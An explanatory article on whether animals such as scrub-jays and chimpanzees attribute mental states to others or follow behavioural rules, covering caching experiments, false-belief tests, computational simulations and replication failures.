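# Theory of Mind or Behavioural Rules in Animals, and What Computational Models Can Settle

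## What is the difference between reading behaviour and reading minds?

Western scrub-jays bury food to eat later (caching), and other jays steal from these stores (pilfering). Suppose a jay buries a worm while a second jay watches from the next cage. Some hours later, with the watcher gone, the first jay digs up the worm and buries it in a new place. This is called re-caching, and scrub-jays often do it after another bird has watched them hide food.

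There are two standard explanations. One is that the jay reasons that the watching bird saw where the worm was buried, so it knows where the worm is and may take it. The other is that the jay follows a rule learned from daily life, such as "if another bird was nearby when you buried food, move the food once you are alone". Both explanations predict the same behaviour. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have argued for more than forty years over which kind of explanation fits jays, ravens, monkeys and apes, and the handbook chapter *Theory of Mind in Nonhuman Primates* (2022) still describes the question as contentious. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) uses a computer simulation to present another explanation, in which stress and memory errors make the bird re-cache its food.

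The jay that reasons about what the watcher knows has a theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing or believing to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who coined the term, called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because attributing them makes predictions possible. Many researchers call the same capacity "mindreading" or "mentalizing".

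A behavioural rule is a learned or innate link from an observable cue to a response or a prediction, without reference to mental states. The cue might be the presence of another bird, the direction of its head, or an unobstructed line between its eyes and the worm. A jay with a theory of mind must start from the same cues, since it has no other access to the watcher's mind. The dispute is about whether the jay also uses the cues to represent that the watcher knows where the worm is. This representation would be an intervening variable, a single internal state that links many cues to many responses.

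A rule in this sense can be quite sophisticated. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, argues that the debate is about what an animal represents (only the observable situation, or the situation plus mental states) and leaves open how the animal came to represent it. Natural selection could build a rule into a species. An animal could learn one by association, as some chimpanzees may have done in a 1979 experiment that Heyes describes. One trainer, dressed in green, shared any food he found, while another, dressed in white, kept it. The chimpanzees came to point the green trainer to the container with food and the white trainer to the empty one. A chimpanzee trying to deceive the white trainer would do this, but so would one that had learned to point to the empty container when the trainer wears white. An animal could also infer a rule by noticing a regularity in what others do and reasoning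 from it to a new case. Heyes quotes an example from the psychologist Josef Perner: if a person watches an object go into one place, does not look when it moves to another, and is to get the object, that person will go to the first place. Anyone who followed this rule would correctly predict the behaviour of people with false beliefs without having any notion of belief.

### The chimpanzee experiments of 1978

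The modern question began with Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had lived in a laboratory since infancy, had learned a simplified visual language and had watched a lot of commercial television. Premack and Woodruff filmed a man in a cage much like hers, struggling to reach bananas. In one film the bananas hung too high, and in another they lay too far outside the bars. In a third a box blocked his reach, and in the last the box was full of heavy cement blocks. Each film ran for thirty seconds. The trainer paused the film for its final five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one showing the solution, and left the room so that he could not give her hints. She put her choice in a set place and rang a bell to call him back.

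Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, where guessing would give about 12. All three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff then gave her problems that had nothing to do with food: a man locked in a cage, a heater that had gone out, an unplugged phonograph, and a hose not attached to its tap. She made no mistakes when the photographs showed quite different objects. When they showed the same object in different states, such as an intact, a twisted and a broken key, she made one error in eight choices.

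Simple matching of objects would not explain the banana results, because every film and photograph contained the same items. But Sarah had spent her life reaching for things and climbing to get at them, so she may just have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. Premack and Woodruff called this the associationist reading and admitted that their first experiment could not rule it out. She might also have put herself in the man's place and chosen what she would have done, which they called empathy. They themselves thought she attributed to the man both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and knowledge (he knows how to get them).

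To test the empathy reading, they made new films with two actors: Keith, Sarah's favourite trainer, and an acquaintance she seemed not to like, whom they called Bill. The photographs now showed the man either succeeding or failing, and most of the failures were mishaps, such as stepping through the box. Sarah picked the success eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill. Her choice depended on who was in trouble, which is hard to explain if she was imagining herself in his place. This also makes the earlier results harder to interpret, because if she was choosing what she would like to happen to Bill, perhaps she had chosen the same way in the earlier tests and had never predicted anything.

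Premack and Woodruff's most direct test of whether Sarah attributed knowledge to others was inconclusive. They showed her an adult and a four-year-old child facing the same six tasks, to see whether she expected the child to do worse. She chose the correct solution five times out of six for each. They concluded that the tasks were too easy, since children of four and a half can do all six. They described their experiments as a defence of the thesis "more in principle than in fact", and guessed that apes would prove better at attributing wants than knowledge. The paper that gave the field its name therefore provides good evidence that a chimpanzee understands problems and their solutions, but much weaker evidence that she understands minds.

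The journal printed replies alongside the article, and three philosophers, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, independently made the same suggestion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) reconstructs it, they worried that an animal can often predict what another will do from its own view of the world, without considering the other's beliefs. If a chimpanzee knows that the food is in the basket and sees a hungry companion searching, it can expect the companion to go to the basket because the food is there. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, also doubted that anyone could tell what Sarah took her task to be, and proposed that the experimenters change the scene while the actor is not looking.

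In Dennett's version, a chimpanzee watches a man take a key, open a locker full of bananas, and leave the key in box A. While the man is away, "Sneaky Pete" moves the key to box B. When the man returns, a chimpanzee that considers only where the key is should expect him to go to box B, while one that attributes a belief to him should expect him to go to box A. This is a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject expects another to act on a belief that the subject knows to be wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes the version that became standard. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly, and younger children tend to fail.

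### Seeing, knowing, not knowing and believing falsely

"Does this animal have a theory of mind?" is several questions, because an animal could attribute some mental states and not others. The example of the jay and its worm shows how the answers can differ.

To attribute seeing, the jay has to work out from the present scene what the other bird can or cannot see from where it stands, which researchers call visual perspective-taking. Krupenye and Call, in *Theory of mind in animals*, divide this into level I, working out whether another sees a thing at all, and level II, working out how the thing looks from the other's side. To attribute knowing, the jay has to keep track of what the other bird saw earlier. A bird that watched the burial an hour ago can still act on what it saw, though the worm is now out of sight. To attribute ignorance, the jay has to register that the other bird lacks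 information the jay itself has. From this the jay can conclude only that the ignorant bird has no particular reason to go to the right spot.

A false belief allows a more specific prediction. If the watcher saw the worm buried by the rock, and the jay then moved it to the log unseen, the watcher should go to the rock. To predict this, the jay has to keep in mind both the worm's real location and the one the watcher would act on, and base its prediction on the second.

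The gap between these states also appears in experiments. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) used the same competitive game to test whether chimpanzees and six-year-old children understood knowledge and false belief. The children understood both. The chimpanzees distinguished a rival who knew from one who did not, but failed the similar test of false belief. In the same year, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work and found good evidence that chimpanzees understand goals, perception and knowledge, but none that they understand false beliefs. A 2016 eye-tracking study has since put that conclusion in dispute. Apes watched films in which someone in a gorilla suit tricked a man, and they tended to look first toward the place where the man would wrongly search. Researchers still disagree about whether these looks show that the apes attributed a belief to him.

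Even a pass on a false-belief test can come from a simpler ability. Medical Xpress (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers told young children the usual story about a boy called Maxi, who does not see someone move his chocolate, but added a third possible location. With two locations, four- and five-year-olds can pass by reasoning that Maxi did not see the move, so he does not know where the chocolate is and will get it wrong. This gives the right answer because there is only one wrong place. With two wrong places, the children guessed between them at random. They had been reasoning about ignorance rather than false belief, and the two-location test could not reveal this. The same doubt applies to animal tests with two hiding places.

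Failing a false-belief test is also hard to interpret. Bloom and German point out that three-year-olds also fail a test that involves no false belief, in which someone takes a photograph, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. The children may have trouble setting aside what they know to be the case, and an ape that fails a false-belief test may have the same trouble. Two-year-olds, who are too young to pass the standard false-belief test, still gesture more towards an out-of-reach toy if their parent was absent when it was put on the shelf, which suggests some sensitivity to what the parent knows.

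### What a computational model of an animal is

So far, both explanations of the jay are stated in English, which leaves important details unspecified. "The bird follows a rule" doesn't specify which cue triggers the rule, how long the bird remembers it or what happens when two rules conflict. "The bird knows that the watcher knows" is just as vague. A computational model is a program or set of equations that specifies what information the animal takes in, what it stores and how it chooses its next action. Researchers run the model and compare its output with what real animals did. Van der Vaart and Hemelrijk (2014), in *"Theory of mind" in animals*, recommend such models as a guard against intuition, because a programmer has to spell out every rule and representation and cannot rely on a reader's sense of what a clever bird would do.

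Researchers use these models to show that a mechanism could produce a behaviour and to argue that animals use that mechanism, and the first kind of result is easily mistaken for the second. Van der Vaart and colleagues gave their simulated jay no capacity to attribute mental states. Stress makes it want to cache more, and memory errors lead it to behave as if food had gone missing. If this simulated bird re-caches in the patterns that experimenters saw in live jays, then those patterns do not require a theory of mind. The match would not establish that live jays work like the program. Testing that requires experiments on the animals, and *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* reports one in which researchers stole from live jays' caches to see whether the stress of the loss made them cache more.

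The other use is model comparison, which scores rival models by how well each predicts the same data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a jay re-caches on 8 of 10 occasions after caching in company and on 2 of 10 after caching alone. A model in which the bird re-caches half the time, regardless of company, gives that sequence of twenty outcomes a probability of about one in a million. A model in which the chance is 0.8 after company and 0.2 otherwise gives it about 45 in a million, so it predicts the record some 47 times better. But the second model has two adjustable numbers and the first has none. Researchers usually subtract a penalty for this flexibility, because a model with enough adjustable numbers will fit any data, including chance patterns.

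This kind of comparison ranks only the models entered in it, and it cannot separate models that make the same predictions. Suppose one simulated jay attributes knowledge to the watcher, while another simply moves its food after company. If both re-cache with chances of 0.8 and 0.2, they get the same score, and more observations of the same kind would leave them tied. Separating them requires a new situation, such as one where a watcher is present but a screen blocks its view of the worm. The knowledge-attributing jay should then leave the worm in place and the rule-following jay should move it, unless the programmer rewrites the rule to depend on line of sight.

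## What do scrub-jays do when another bird has watched them hide food?

Western scrub-jays on the campus of the University of California, Davis, carry off the sandwiches and scraps that people leave behind and bury them. The psychologist Nicola Clayton, who worked there, noticed that a jay would often bury food while other jays were nearby, fly to a perch, wait until they had left, and then come back and move the food. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson (2006), in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, trace their experiments on re-caching to this observation. Watching the campus birds could not show why they moved the food, because a jay might move some of its food whenever it returns to a store, whether or not another bird had watched. To find out, an experimenter has to compare what the same bird does when another bird has watched it bury food and when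 none has.

Other jays can steal the food a scrub-jay hides. Corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, remember where they have seen others hide food, so a thief can wait until the owner has gone and take the food without having to fight a stronger bird for it.

### The laboratory method

The experimenters remove a jay's food overnight so that it is hungry in the morning. They then give it a plastic ice-cube tray filled with sand or ground corn, and a bowl of wax worms, moth larvae that scrub-jays prefer to almost any other food. For fifteen minutes, the jay eats some of the worms and buries others in the tray's hollows. Toy building bricks around each tray make it look different from every other tray, so the bird has to remember that particular one. The jays need no training because they cache food naturally.

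A second jay sits in the neighbouring cage. In some sessions it can see the jay with the worms, and in others a towel or screen blocks its view. The experimenters then remove the tray and count the buried worms. About three hours later they return it with an unfamiliar tray, and the jay that buried the worms has ten minutes to dig them up and eat them, leave them or rebury them. It does this in private unless the experiment tests the effect of who is present at recovery. Since a bird can rebury only the worms it has dug up, the most useful measure is the share of recovered worms that it reburies.

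The recovery session is the same whether or not the jay had a watcher in the morning, so if the jay re-caches more after being watched, the cause must be something it carried over from the morning. Each jay gets only about three trials of each kind, and the experimenters never let it dig up the worms it has re-cached, so it has no chance during the experiment to learn that moving food is useful. Clayton and her colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is artificial in one respect, because a laboratory jay has to wait for the tray instead of deciding when to return to its stores, as a wild jay does.

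### Re-caching after company

Nathan Emery and Clayton published the first of these experiments in 2001. They gave seven jays three watched and three private caching sessions each at Davis, and later repeated the procedure with the same birds at Cambridge. At Davis the jays re-cached 44 per cent of the worms they dug up after watched sessions and 6 per cent after private ones. At Cambridge the figures were 28 and 8 per cent. After watched sessions the jays put most of the re-cached worms in places they had not used in the morning, which the watcher could not have known about. They needed about the same number of searches to find their first worm in both conditions, so there was no clear sign that the watcher had disturbed their memory.

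This result fits both standard explanations. The jay may move the worms because it understands that the watcher knows where they are, or because it follows a rule to move food that it hid while another bird was present.

The result could also arise if being watched in the morning left a jay with a general urge to re-cache any food it came across in the afternoon. Emery and Clayton tested this by having the same seven birds fill two trays in quick succession, one in front of a watcher and one in private. Three hours later they gave both trays back at once. The jays re-cached 45 per cent of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4 per cent of those from the private tray, so the effect of being watched was tied to a particular tray. On the mentalistic reading, the jay remembers which of its two stores the other bird knows about. The critics can keep their rule by tying it to the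 tray, so that a jay moves food out of any tray it filled while another bird was present. The simulated bird of van der Vaart and colleagues also re-caches more from the watched tray, although at recovery it has no memory of having been watched.

### Thieves and innocents

The seven jays in these experiments had watched another jay hide food in an earlier memory study, and the experimenters had then let them steal from its tray. Emery and Clayton also tested two more groups of seven in the watched and private sessions. One group had often watched other jays cache but had never had the chance to steal. The other had stolen from another jay's tray, but had heard and not seen that jay hide its food.

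The birds with no history of theft rarely re-cached, moving 10 per cent of recovered worms after watched sessions and 6 per cent after private ones. The birds that had stolen food without watching it being hidden re-cached 44 per cent after watched sessions and 9 per cent after private ones, much as the original group had done at Davis. Re-caching in response to being watched therefore depended on experience of stealing.

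Clayton and her colleagues call this ability experience projection, which means using one's own past experience to infer what another individual experiences or will do. In their account, a jay that has stolen food realises that the watching bird might do the same. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. A caged jay may normally feel safe from a neighbour that cannot reach its worms, and only birds that have raided another's tray have learned that trays can move between cages. Being watched would therefore worry only the birds that have stolen, even if they have no idea what the watcher is thinking.

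Clayton and colleagues use the thief result to argue against the two usual simple explanations. If re-caching were innate, they reason, the inexperienced birds would have done it too. If it were a habit strengthened by reward, the birds would have needed to profit from it, and they never recovered a re-cached worm in these experiments. Neither argument is conclusive. An innate tendency can stay dormant until some experience triggers it, and stealing could be that experience. The jays were also adults with years of caching behind them, so they could have been rewarded for re-caching before the experiments began.

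Emery and Clayton also tested each group separately and concluded that the groups differed because being watched had a reliable effect on the thieves but not on the innocents. They reported no direct test of one group against another. The innocent birds did re-cache slightly more after watched sessions, and with seven birds that re-cached so rarely, the test could not have detected a small effect. The gap between 44 and 10 per cent is large, so the conclusion may well be right, but it rests on groups of seven whose histories came from an earlier experiment.

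### Choosing where to hide

Jays re-cache food after the watcher has gone, but they also seem to protect it while the watcher is still there, by choosing where to put it. In 2004 Joanna Dally, Emery and Clayton gave scrub-jays one tray in bright light and one in shade. The jays put about 80 per cent of their worms in the shade when a watcher was present, but used both trays equally in private. On the mentalistic reading, the jay understands that another bird sees less well into a dark place, while critics propose that it follows only a rule to prefer dark places when another bird is about.

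Dally, Emery and Clayton (2005), in *Cache protection strategies by western scrub-jays, Aphelocoma californica*, then tested distance and barriers in three experiments. With one tray near the watcher and one farther away, the jays preferred the far tray, but only when the watcher could see them. When the far tray was also out of the watcher's sight, they put most of their worms there. Either distance or visibility could have explained that preference, so in the last experiment both trays were equally far from the watcher and only one was out of its view. The jays preferred the hidden tray when they were watched and had no preference when they were not.

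The jays always put some worms, about a fifth to a quarter, in the riskier tray, which was the bright, near or visible one. In the second experiment, they repeatedly moved the worms they had buried in full view while the watcher looked on, which Dally and colleagues suggest may confuse a thief. When the jays recovered their food in private, they re-cached mainly the worms from the risky tray and left the rest where they were. It is hard to explain why a jay with a theory of mind would use the risky tray at all. Dally and colleagues propose that spreading the food may be the best protection, because a thief then cannot predict where it is.

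The mentalistic account of the barrier result is that the jay works out what the watcher can see from its cage. Van der Vaart and colleagues propose instead that the jay follows a rule of caching where onlookers are difficult to see. The rule works because an opaque panel that hides the tray from the watcher also hides the watcher from the jay at the tray. A jay that simply feels more comfortable when no rival is in view will therefore end up caching behind the panel. Separating these explanations requires a case in which the bird cannot see the rival but the rival might see the bird, as in the peephole experiment in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar et al., 2016).

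Selective re-caching from the near tray is harder to explain by a learned rule. Van der Vaart and colleagues, who are not defending theory of mind, point out that a jay learning such a rule would have to remember how far each store had been from each onlooker and connect those distances with later thefts. In a small aviary the distances vary so little that the connection would be hard to detect. The researchers instead attribute the extra re-caching to failed searches, which are more common at the near tray because it holds fewer worms.

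Another possible explanation needs neither a theory of mind nor a rule about food. Jays may dislike being close to other jays, or like being close to solid objects, and bury more food where they spend more time. Legg, Ostojić and Clayton (2016), in *Caching at a distance*, tested this with seven Eurasian jays, a territorial species that tolerates others poorly. Each jay could move between compartments near to and far from a dominant bird, with a caching tray in each. When observed, the typical jay buried no peanuts in the near compartment and four in the far one. In private, it buried three in the near compartment and seven in the far one, though the seven birds as a group showed no preference.

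The researchers then replaced the peanut halves with powdered peanut, which a jay can eat but cannot cache. If the jays were avoiding a dominant neighbour in general, they should have fed at the far bowl, but they took only about 20 per cent of their food there when a dominant bird was watching. A general dislike of company therefore can't explain why they cached far away, but the rule "cache far from others" still could. Legg and colleagues note that the scrub-jays in the 2005 experiments spent similar amounts of time behind clear and opaque barriers but preferred to cache behind the opaque ones. The evidence from Clark's nutcrackers, another food-storing corvid, is mixed. In one study they did not favour a distant place over a near one, even though thieves raided only the near one, but in a later study with a procedure like Dally's they did.

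Gert Stulp and colleagues tested the role of hearing in 2009. They gave scrub-jays one tray of pebbles, which rattle when a bird buries something in them, and one tray of soil, which makes little noise. When another jay could hear but not see them, the jays put a smaller share of their food in the pebbles than when they were alone or when the other jay could both see and hear them. This would fit jays understanding that noise gives their position away to a listener and matters less when the other bird is watching anyway. Critics propose instead that jays follow a rule of keeping quiet when a rival is audible but out of sight, which they could learn from being interrupted. The result is harder to explain by a simple preference for quiet places near company, because a bird with that preference would also have avoided the pebbles when the other jay could see it. Legg and colleagues report that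 Eurasian jays also choose the quieter material when another jay is present but out of sight.

### Remembering who watched

A scrub-jay's risk of theft depends on which bird is watching. Clayton told Science News' *Jay Watch* (2006) that high-ranking jays typically steal from lower-ranking ones, that low-ranking jays sometimes rob each other but not their superiors, and that jays let their mates raid their stores without protest. Dally, Emery and Clayton (2006), in *Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When*, asked whether jays adjust their behaviour to these differences.

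In one experiment, jays hid food in a near and a far tray, either in private or in front of a dominant bird, a subordinate bird or their mate. They favoured the far tray in front of a dominant or subordinate bird, but not in front of their mate. When they returned to the trays alone, they re-cached more after a dominant bird had watched than after any other session. They also appeared to re-cache mainly from the near tray after watched sessions, but van der Vaart and colleagues, who simulated the experiment, note that nine birds were too few for a statistical test of this. On the mentalist account, the jay remembers which bird saw the food and judges how likely that bird is to steal it. Critics propose that the jay simply re-caches more after caching near a bird it fears, which requires it to rank its neighbours but not to consider what they know.

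The other experiment used observers of similar rank and varied which tray each had seen being filled. A jay filled one tray in front of one observer, then a second tray in front of another. At recovery, one of the two observers was in the neighbouring cage, and the jay mostly moved worms out of the tray that this observer had seen it fill. Dally and colleagues found no evidence that the jays chose the tray by responding to the observer's behaviour, such as staring at the tray where it knew there was food.

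This is the scrub-jay result that is hardest to explain with a simple rule. Both trays had a watcher, so neither the rule "move food from any tray that you filled in company" nor a general fear of dominant birds predicts more re-caching from one tray than the other. The jay has to connect a particular tray with a particular bird. On the mentalistic reading, it remembers what this observer does and does not know. Van der Vaart and colleagues answer that the sight of the observer may revive the stress the jay felt while caching in front of it and lead the jay to re-cache the food it associates with that memory, without intending to keep those worms from that bird. This explanation requires them to add to their own model, because their simulated bird does not remember who was present.

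Both readings assume that the jay links a tray with a bird. The experiment shows that jays form this link and act on it hours later, but it cannot show whether the link means "this bird knows about that tray" or only "this bird was there when I filled that tray". A test with a watcher behind a screen, as in the earlier example, would separate the two. *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals*, which summarises the study, reports that Dally and colleagues said the jays' behaviour does not require a humanlike theory of mind and might come from inborn tendencies combined with particular ways of learning. Clayton was similarly careful when she spoke to Science News. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, who had no part in the work, called the birds' powers "impressive" and agreed with her caution.

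### How far can anyone rely on these results?

All the scrub-jay findings described so far come from Clayton's group, which often used the same hand-raised birds in successive experiments. The difference in re-caching between watched and private sessions is the best supported. Emery and Clayton found it at Davis, at Cambridge and again in the two-tray version, and James Thom and Clayton repeated it in 2013. The effect may depend on a live observer, though. *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays* (2018), which uses the newer name for the same species, reports that the jays cached and re-cached no differently when the watcher was a bird on video. The most likely explanation is that jays do not recognise a bird on a screen as a bird, in which case the result is better evidence about the limits of video than about how jays respond to being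 watched.

The most serious challenge concerns Eurasian jays. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio and colleagues (2021) tried to build on two earlier successes from their own laboratory. In the first, *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, Legg and Clayton (2014) gave jays one tray behind a clear panel and one behind an opaque panel. The birds put a larger share of their food behind the opaque panel when another jay was in the next compartment than when they were alone.

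The other success, by Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues in 2017, concerned what the watcher wanted. A jay that has eaten its fill of peanuts loses interest in peanuts for a while but still wants other foods, an effect known as specific satiety. The jays tended to cache the food that the watcher had just eaten its fill of, which it was less likely to steal. They did so even when they had not seen the watcher eat. The watcher's behaviour during caching was probably enough to guide them, so the result was never strong evidence of theory of mind, though it suggested that the jays responded to a sign of another bird's desire.

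Amodio and colleagues tested whether jays could combine information about what a watcher can see and what it wants. In their first experiment, a jay could hide one kind of nut in a visible or a hidden tray, watched by a bird that had eaten its fill of either that nut or a different one. A watcher that had filled up on a different nut would still want the kind being hidden, so a jay combining both kinds of information should use the hidden tray more in that case. In the second experiment, the jay had peanuts and macadamia nuts but only one tray, which the watcher could see in some trials and not in others. When the watcher could see the tray, the jay should cache more of whichever nut the watcher was tired of.

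Neither prediction held, and the researchers then tested the original effects. Their third experiment was a shortened version of Legg and Clayton's, and the fourth repeated the original in full, with two trials in front of a dominant bird, two in front of a subordinate bird and two in private. The fifth tested whether the clear barrier in the second experiment had interfered with the 2017 effect. The table gives the median share of food that the jays hid in the way the researchers were measuring. If the jays had behaved as the earlier studies suggest, the first figure in each row would have been clearly larger than the second.

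| Experiment | Share measured | Expected to be larger | Expected to be smaller | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuts in the hidden tray | 0.17 (watcher full of a different nut) | 0.50 (watcher full of the same nut) | 0.21 |
| 2, tray in view | Peanuts among nuts cached | 0.33 (watcher full of peanuts) | 0.50 (watcher full of macadamias) | 0.83 |
| 3 | Nuts in the hidden tray | 0.71 (watched) | 0.54 (private) | 0.59 |
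| 4 | Nuts in the hidden tray | 0.50 (watched) | 0.44 (private) | 0.56 |
| 5, clear barrier | Peanuts among nuts cached | 0.17 (watcher full of peanuts) | 0.10 (watcher full of macadamias) | 0.43 |
| 5, no barrier | Peanuts among nuts cached | 0.12 (watcher full of peanuts) | 0.25 (watcher full of macadamias) | 0.91 |

Each row is based on seven birds. None of the differences is statistically significant, and in half the rows the difference is in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Amodio and colleagues got the same result when they analysed the number of nuts instead of the share.

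Detlef Weigel, the editor who handled this paper for eLife, praised it in the published decision letter as rigorous and transparent, and wrote that the failure "raises important questions for the field". One reviewer asked for a fuller account of what the negative results would mean for the study of bird cognition if they held up.

### What seven birds can show

Amodio and colleagues give low statistical power as one explanation for their results. Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect, and it is low with seven birds. The usual test in this literature, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the birds' changes between two conditions by size and calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as lopsided. If all seven birds change in the same direction, that probability is 2 in 128, or about 0.016, which is below the customary threshold of 0.05. If one bird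 changes in the other direction, the probability stays below the threshold only if that bird's change is among the two smallest. If two birds do, the probability is always above the threshold.

Suppose the effect is real and each jay has an 80 per cent chance (an invented figure) of changing in the predicted direction. All seven will do so in about 21 per cent of experiments, and at least six in about 58 per cent. A researcher who repeats the experiment with seven such birds will therefore miss the effect more than four times in ten. One failed replication of this size is weak evidence against the effect, although five experiments in a row without a significant result are harder to dismiss.

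The same arithmetic applies to the original studies, because a small experiment reaches significance only when its birds happen to behave very uniformly. If journals publish only the significant experiments, the published effects will look larger than they are. Amodio and colleagues think this probably happened to the two effects they tried to repeat. They know of one other attempt to repeat the 2017 result, an unpublished one from 2019, which also failed.

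The measurements were even cruder because the jays cached so few items. The typical bird cached fewer than two items per trial in the fourth experiment and about two and a half in Legg and Clayton's original. When a jay buries two nuts, putting one of them in the other tray changes the share in the hidden tray by 50 percentage points. More trials per bird would help, even without more birds.

Another explanation is that the birds had changed. Amodio and colleagues worked about five years after the original studies, with jays from the same two colonies. Older jays may care less about rivals. They may also have learned that protecting food is pointless, since in this laboratory the watcher never gets into the next compartment and the jays usually find their food untouched. The birds buried about as much as before, but they could have stopped guarding what they cached. When a reviewer asked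 how familiar the birds had been with the equipment before the original studies, the researchers replied that jays often cache in front of others in the aviary, and that they meant the birds may have learned that protection was pointless with these particular barriers and trays.

This explanation fits the 2017 result better than the 2014 one. According to the researchers' list of birds, four of the seven jays in the fifth experiment had been tested in 2017. Only one of the nine that reached the full repeat of Legg and Clayton's experiment had been a cacher in the original. Two other birds from the original study dropped out during the preliminary sessions, in which a jay had to bury at least one item next to each side of the barrier. The repeat used the same equipment and laboratory but mostly different birds, so ageing in the original birds cannot explain its result.

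Amodio and colleagues raise a third possibility, that the methods of the whole field produce unreliable findings. They do not claim to have shown this. Their experiments cover one species and two effects, and they point to a related finding that has held up. Male Eurasian jays adjust the food they give their mates to what the female has recently eaten, and the same males have done so in several studies. Courtship feeding may matter more to jays than guarding nuts that are never stolen. None of the five experiments tested re-caching or used scrub-jays, so they do not overturn the results of 2001 and 2006. But those results come from similar numbers of birds and the same research tradition, and the reasons for doubting the size of the Eurasian jay effects also apply to them.

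Amodio and colleagues recommend that researchers register their predictions in advance and check that they can reproduce an earlier effect in their own birds before building on it. When they wrote, no other laboratory in the world kept Eurasian jays, so an independent check was not possible for that species.

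## Why can a behavioural rule explain almost any result, and does simplicity favour it?

A behavioural rule must be fairly elaborate to explain some scrub-jay results. For example, to explain why a jay re-caches from the tray that a particular bird had watched, the rule must mention both the tray and the bird. Researchers studying chimpanzees ran into the same difficulty, and the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues argued from it that a rule about observable cues could have produced anything an animal does in an ordinary experiment of this kind.

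### A contest over hidden fruit

By the late 1990s, laboratory tests had produced little evidence that chimpanzees understand what others see. In most of them, a chimpanzee had to beg food from a human or follow a human's hints about where food was. Wild chimpanzees usually compete for food that one animal can keep to itself, so Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello thought a contest between chimpanzees would be a fairer test.

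*Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) describes contests over food between a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) The two animals waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room. Their doors were slightly open, so each could watch an experimenter put two pieces of food in the middle room and could see the other animal watching. One piece was in the open, and the other was on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant couldn't see it. The experimenters then opened the doors fully. Dominant chimpanzees take all the food they can see, so a subordinate that knows what its rival can see should go for the hidden piece.

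The subordinates took the hidden piece significantly more often than the visible one. They could have done this by watching which piece the dominant headed for, so the experimenters gave them a short head start and, on some trials, kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinates had chosen. They still preferred the hidden piece. The preference disappeared when a transparent barrier replaced the opaque one. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, considers this result particularly important because these chimpanzees had never met a transparent barrier in a contest. When the same animals played the dominant role against weaker rivals, they took the visible piece first and usually got both.

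In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello then tested whether a subordinate also takes account of what its rival saw earlier. They hung two cloth bags in the middle cage as barriers and put one piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one bag. The subordinate always watched. In the "uninformed" condition, the dominant's door stayed shut while they placed the fruit. In the "misinformed" condition, the dominant saw them put the fruit behind one bag, and they then shut its door and moved the fruit behind the other. Each condition had a control in which the dominant saw everything. In all four cases, the subordinate faced the same scene when it chose: two bags, fruit behind one of them, and a closed door on the far side.

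Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairings, with four trials per condition for each pairing. In the uninformed condition, eight of the nine got a larger share of the fruit than in the control, and the ninth showed no difference. Chance alone would produce a result this uniform about once in 256 experiments. The misinformed condition gave the same result. Most of the subordinates sometimes refused to compete when the dominant had seen the fruit, and sat in their cage for the full thirty seconds staring at its closed door. The subordinates did not improve over the four sessions, so there is no sign that they learned the right choice during the experiment.

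In another experiment, the subordinate and a dominant both watched food being hidden. During a ninety-second break, the experimenters sometimes replaced the dominant with another that had not seen where the food was. Seven of the eight subordinates got more food when they faced the newcomer, and the eighth did equally well against both. The subordinates had apparently kept track of which individual had watched.

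A further experiment used two pieces of fruit, and the dominant knew the location of only one, but the subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the dominants having learned to follow the subordinate to whichever bag it approached. The dominants did this on 34 per cent of trials, and the subordinate's choice hardly matters against a rival that follows it. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers devised it after seeing the result. This was also the only one of the three experiments in which a subordinate had to choose between food its rival knew about and food its rival did not.

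### A rule that makes the same choices

Hare and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. A dominant might frighten the subordinate off by watching the hiding, but subordinates went for the fruit in the misinformed condition, where the dominant had also watched. A dominant might also lay claim to a place by staring at it. In 2000 the researchers had hidden food on the dominant's side of a barrier, where only the dominant could see it, and the subordinates chose at random, so the dominant's behaviour had neither drawn them to the place nor driven them from it.

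These controls exclude particular rules, but others remain. Krupenye and Call describe the rule that critics usually propose, that animals tend to go after desirable things in their line of gaze. A chimpanzee could learn this from years of losing food to others. If it follows the rule, it will leave the fruit in the open and take the fruit behind the barrier. It will treat fruit behind a transparent barrier as if it were in the open, if it counts only opaque objects as interrupting the line.

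The 2001 results require a longer rule. It has to cover the past, because the dominant's door is shut at the time of choice, and it has to distinguish individuals, because of the newcomers. Under one such rule, the subordinate leaves the food alone if there is a clear line from its present rival's eyes to the food, or if there was one when the food was last put down. This rule never mentions seeing or knowing, yet it predicts every positive result in the two sets of experiments. It also makes the same wrong prediction as the mind-reading account, that the subordinate will prefer the piece the dominant did not see hidden.

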